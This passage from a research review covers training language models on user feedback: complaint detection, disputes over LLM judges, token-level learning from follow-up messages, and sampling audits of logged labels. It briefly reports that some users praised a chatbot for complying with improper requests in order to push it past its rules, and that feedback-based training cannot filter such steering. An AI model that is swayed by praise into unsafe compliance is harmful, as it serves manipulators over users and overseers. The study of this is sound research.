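Praise could mislead even when the detector identified it correctly. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. Liu and colleagues read them and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for complying with improper ones. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules, and praised it to encourage it further.

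Refusals, however, were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, which suggests that users of these chatbots did not complain much more about refusals than about other responses. But refusals made up less than 3% of the responses, so each sample of 1,000 contained at most about 30.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints are useful for training. They took responses that had apparently drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from scratch or using the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of rewrite. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores for the WildChat data.

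| | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

With LMSYS data, using the complaints improved one of the two MT-Bench scores and again lowered both WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow instructions less closely. False alarms may also have contributed. If the detector was as imprecise here as on the labelled conversations, about four in ten of the messages it flagged as complaints were ordinary messages.

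Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automated judges are at fault. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise responses with and without the user's feedback. They then gave the feedback to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had it judge whether each revision resolved the issue. Finally, they had it compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

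The tests on real conversations used only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan, the first recipe was still a reasonable answer. A language model filtered the complaints and kept 47.9% of them, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of the 165 decisions checked. A labelling rule that counts every complaint against the response would therefore produce many labels that are wrong for other users.

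| Real users' issues | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the corrected answer when only feedback had led to a correction | 34% | 54% |

If these figures are right, a judge that does not see the feedback can make useful feedback look harmful. But the last row treats the first judge's decisions as correct, and people often disagreed with them. On 63 real cases, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the apparent mistakes in comparing the answers may therefore have been mistakes about which answer was corrected. The test of resolution also favours revisions that use the feedback, because the judge checks for what the feedback requested.

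The evidence from artificial errors is stronger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted mistakes in answers to difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a program or leaving out an essential step. People and the judge agreed much better on these answers, with a kappa of 0.81. In the 205 cases where the large model fixed the mistake only with feedback, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time and the faulty one 39.0%.

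Language model judges may miss errors that they could not fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the mistake without help, but in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback. A test that uses a language model's verdicts instead of logged labels may therefore have different systematic errors.

Hiding the complaint from the reward model can explain only part of what Liu and colleagues found. On LMSYS data, their reward model preferred rewrites that used the complaint to rewrites from scratch in 19% of cases when it did not see the complaint, and in 48% when it did. The rewrites that used the complaint therefore had no advantage even when the reward model could see it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions of single answers and did no training, so they did not test the explanation that training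 on complaints makes a model follow instructions less closely.

The two groups partly asked different questions. Feedback can help fix the problem a user complained about, but training on the result can still make answers worse for people who wanted something different. A better test would have both the user who complained and other people with the same request compare the two revisions, without knowing which one used the complaint. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user can check the result, and drawing no conclusion from unclear reactions.

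### Training on complaints

Two other experiments trained models on follow-up messages and got better results, though only partly because of the messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite responses using what WildChat users said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. OpenAI's o3 compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The win rate was 32.5% before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites from scratch, and 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by users. Most of the improvement came from rewriting and training, and the users' messages added about six points. On two standard benchmarks, the messages added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

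The method also depended heavily on filtering with existing reward models, which removed low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original response. With the filter, the gains over the untrained model were 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones. Without it, they were only 2.5 and 3.3.

Jin and colleagues also had ten people compare 50 answers each, who preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the whole method works, but it does not show how much the feedback contributed, because the participants did not compare guided rewrites with rewrites from scratch.

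Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both a separate reward model and labels for whole responses. The language model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of a response, first from the conversation x alone and then with the user's next message o added as a hint. The training signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ].

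Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it. For example, if a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they wanted only one word, training makes the extra words less likely. In the examples the researchers examined, when the next message was about something else, the probabilities with and without the hint were nearly equal. Training on such messages therefore changes little, and they need not count for or against a response.

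They trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of 14,000 WildChat conversations. One set was rich in feedback, and the other was a random sample.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
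| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

IFEval and MMLU-Pro are particularly relevant to the dispute about judges because a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions or matches the correct choice. The selected conversations improved both scores by about a point, while the random ones improved IFEval by 0.6 and left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. Follow-up messages can therefore carry a real signal, though it was small in these tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, such as the praise that Liu and colleagues found after improper requests.

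### An audit by region

A developer who cannot fully trust either the log or an automated judge needs people to judge some of the responses. The choice of responses affects how useful these judgements are.

Random samples easily miss rare errors, such as the 0.31% of labels that Peng and colleagues corrected. The probability that 100 random responses include none of them is

(1 − 0.0031)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73.

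Suppose, however, that all of these errors are in one region of the log, such as refusals, and that the region contains 1% of responses. Then 31% of the labels in that region are wrong, and sampling from it directly makes the errors easy to find.

| Responses judged | Expected number from the region | Expected errors of this kind | Probability of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1 | 0.3 | 73% |
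| 1,000 at random | 10 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 10 from the region | 10 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 100 from the region | 100 | 31 | Practically zero |

Ten responses from the right region are about as informative here as a thousand from the whole log. A hundred from that region give a usable estimate of its error rate, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

To estimate the error rate for the whole log, the developer must weight each group by its size. If refusals make up 1% of the log, and 31% of their labels and 5% of all other labels are wrong, the overall rate is 0.01 × 31% + 0.99 × 5% ≈ 5.3%. Pooling 100 judgements from each group without weights would give 18%. Applying the 53% from Gao and colleagues to a whole collection is misleading for the same reason.

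The developer rarely knows in advance which region has the errors. With a budget of 1,000 judgements, the developer can divide the log into 20 regions by type of request and response, and judge 50 responses from each. If 10% of a region's labels are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. If a region is too broad, though, the sample may miss errors concentrated in a small part of it. For example, if the errors affect only refusals to people who mention self-harm, and those are 5% of all refusals, a sample of 50 refusals will include only two or three of them on average.

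Another way to find errors, based on Gao and colleagues' selection method, is to judge the silent responses that a model rates most likely to be good. Cases where two signals conflict are also worth checking. Neither approach can find errors that both the model and the signals miss, so some of the responses to be judged should be chosen at random.

Before trusting an audit, the developer should also have two people independently judge some of the same responses to check whether they agree. If they cannot agree on which responses in a region are good, the developer cannot use their judgements to show that the logged labels are wrong there. Long answers on specialised subjects can be too difficult for ordinary annotators to judge, which is why Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not collect human comparisons of the revised answers.

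The developer can use the audit's judgements to test the reward model as well as the labels, by checking how often, in each region, the model gives the higher score to the response that people judged better. Fifty pairs from a region would be enough to reveal a model that scores the worse response higher in seven out of ten cases, even if the region is too small to affect the model's average accuracy.

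The results of Zhu and colleagues are a reason to train on these judgements, especially those that contradict the log, and the developer could also use them for calibration on stated preferences. But a judgement used for training or calibration is no longer an independent test, so the developer has to divide the sample before looking at the results. The developer also needs new judgements once training has changed the policy.
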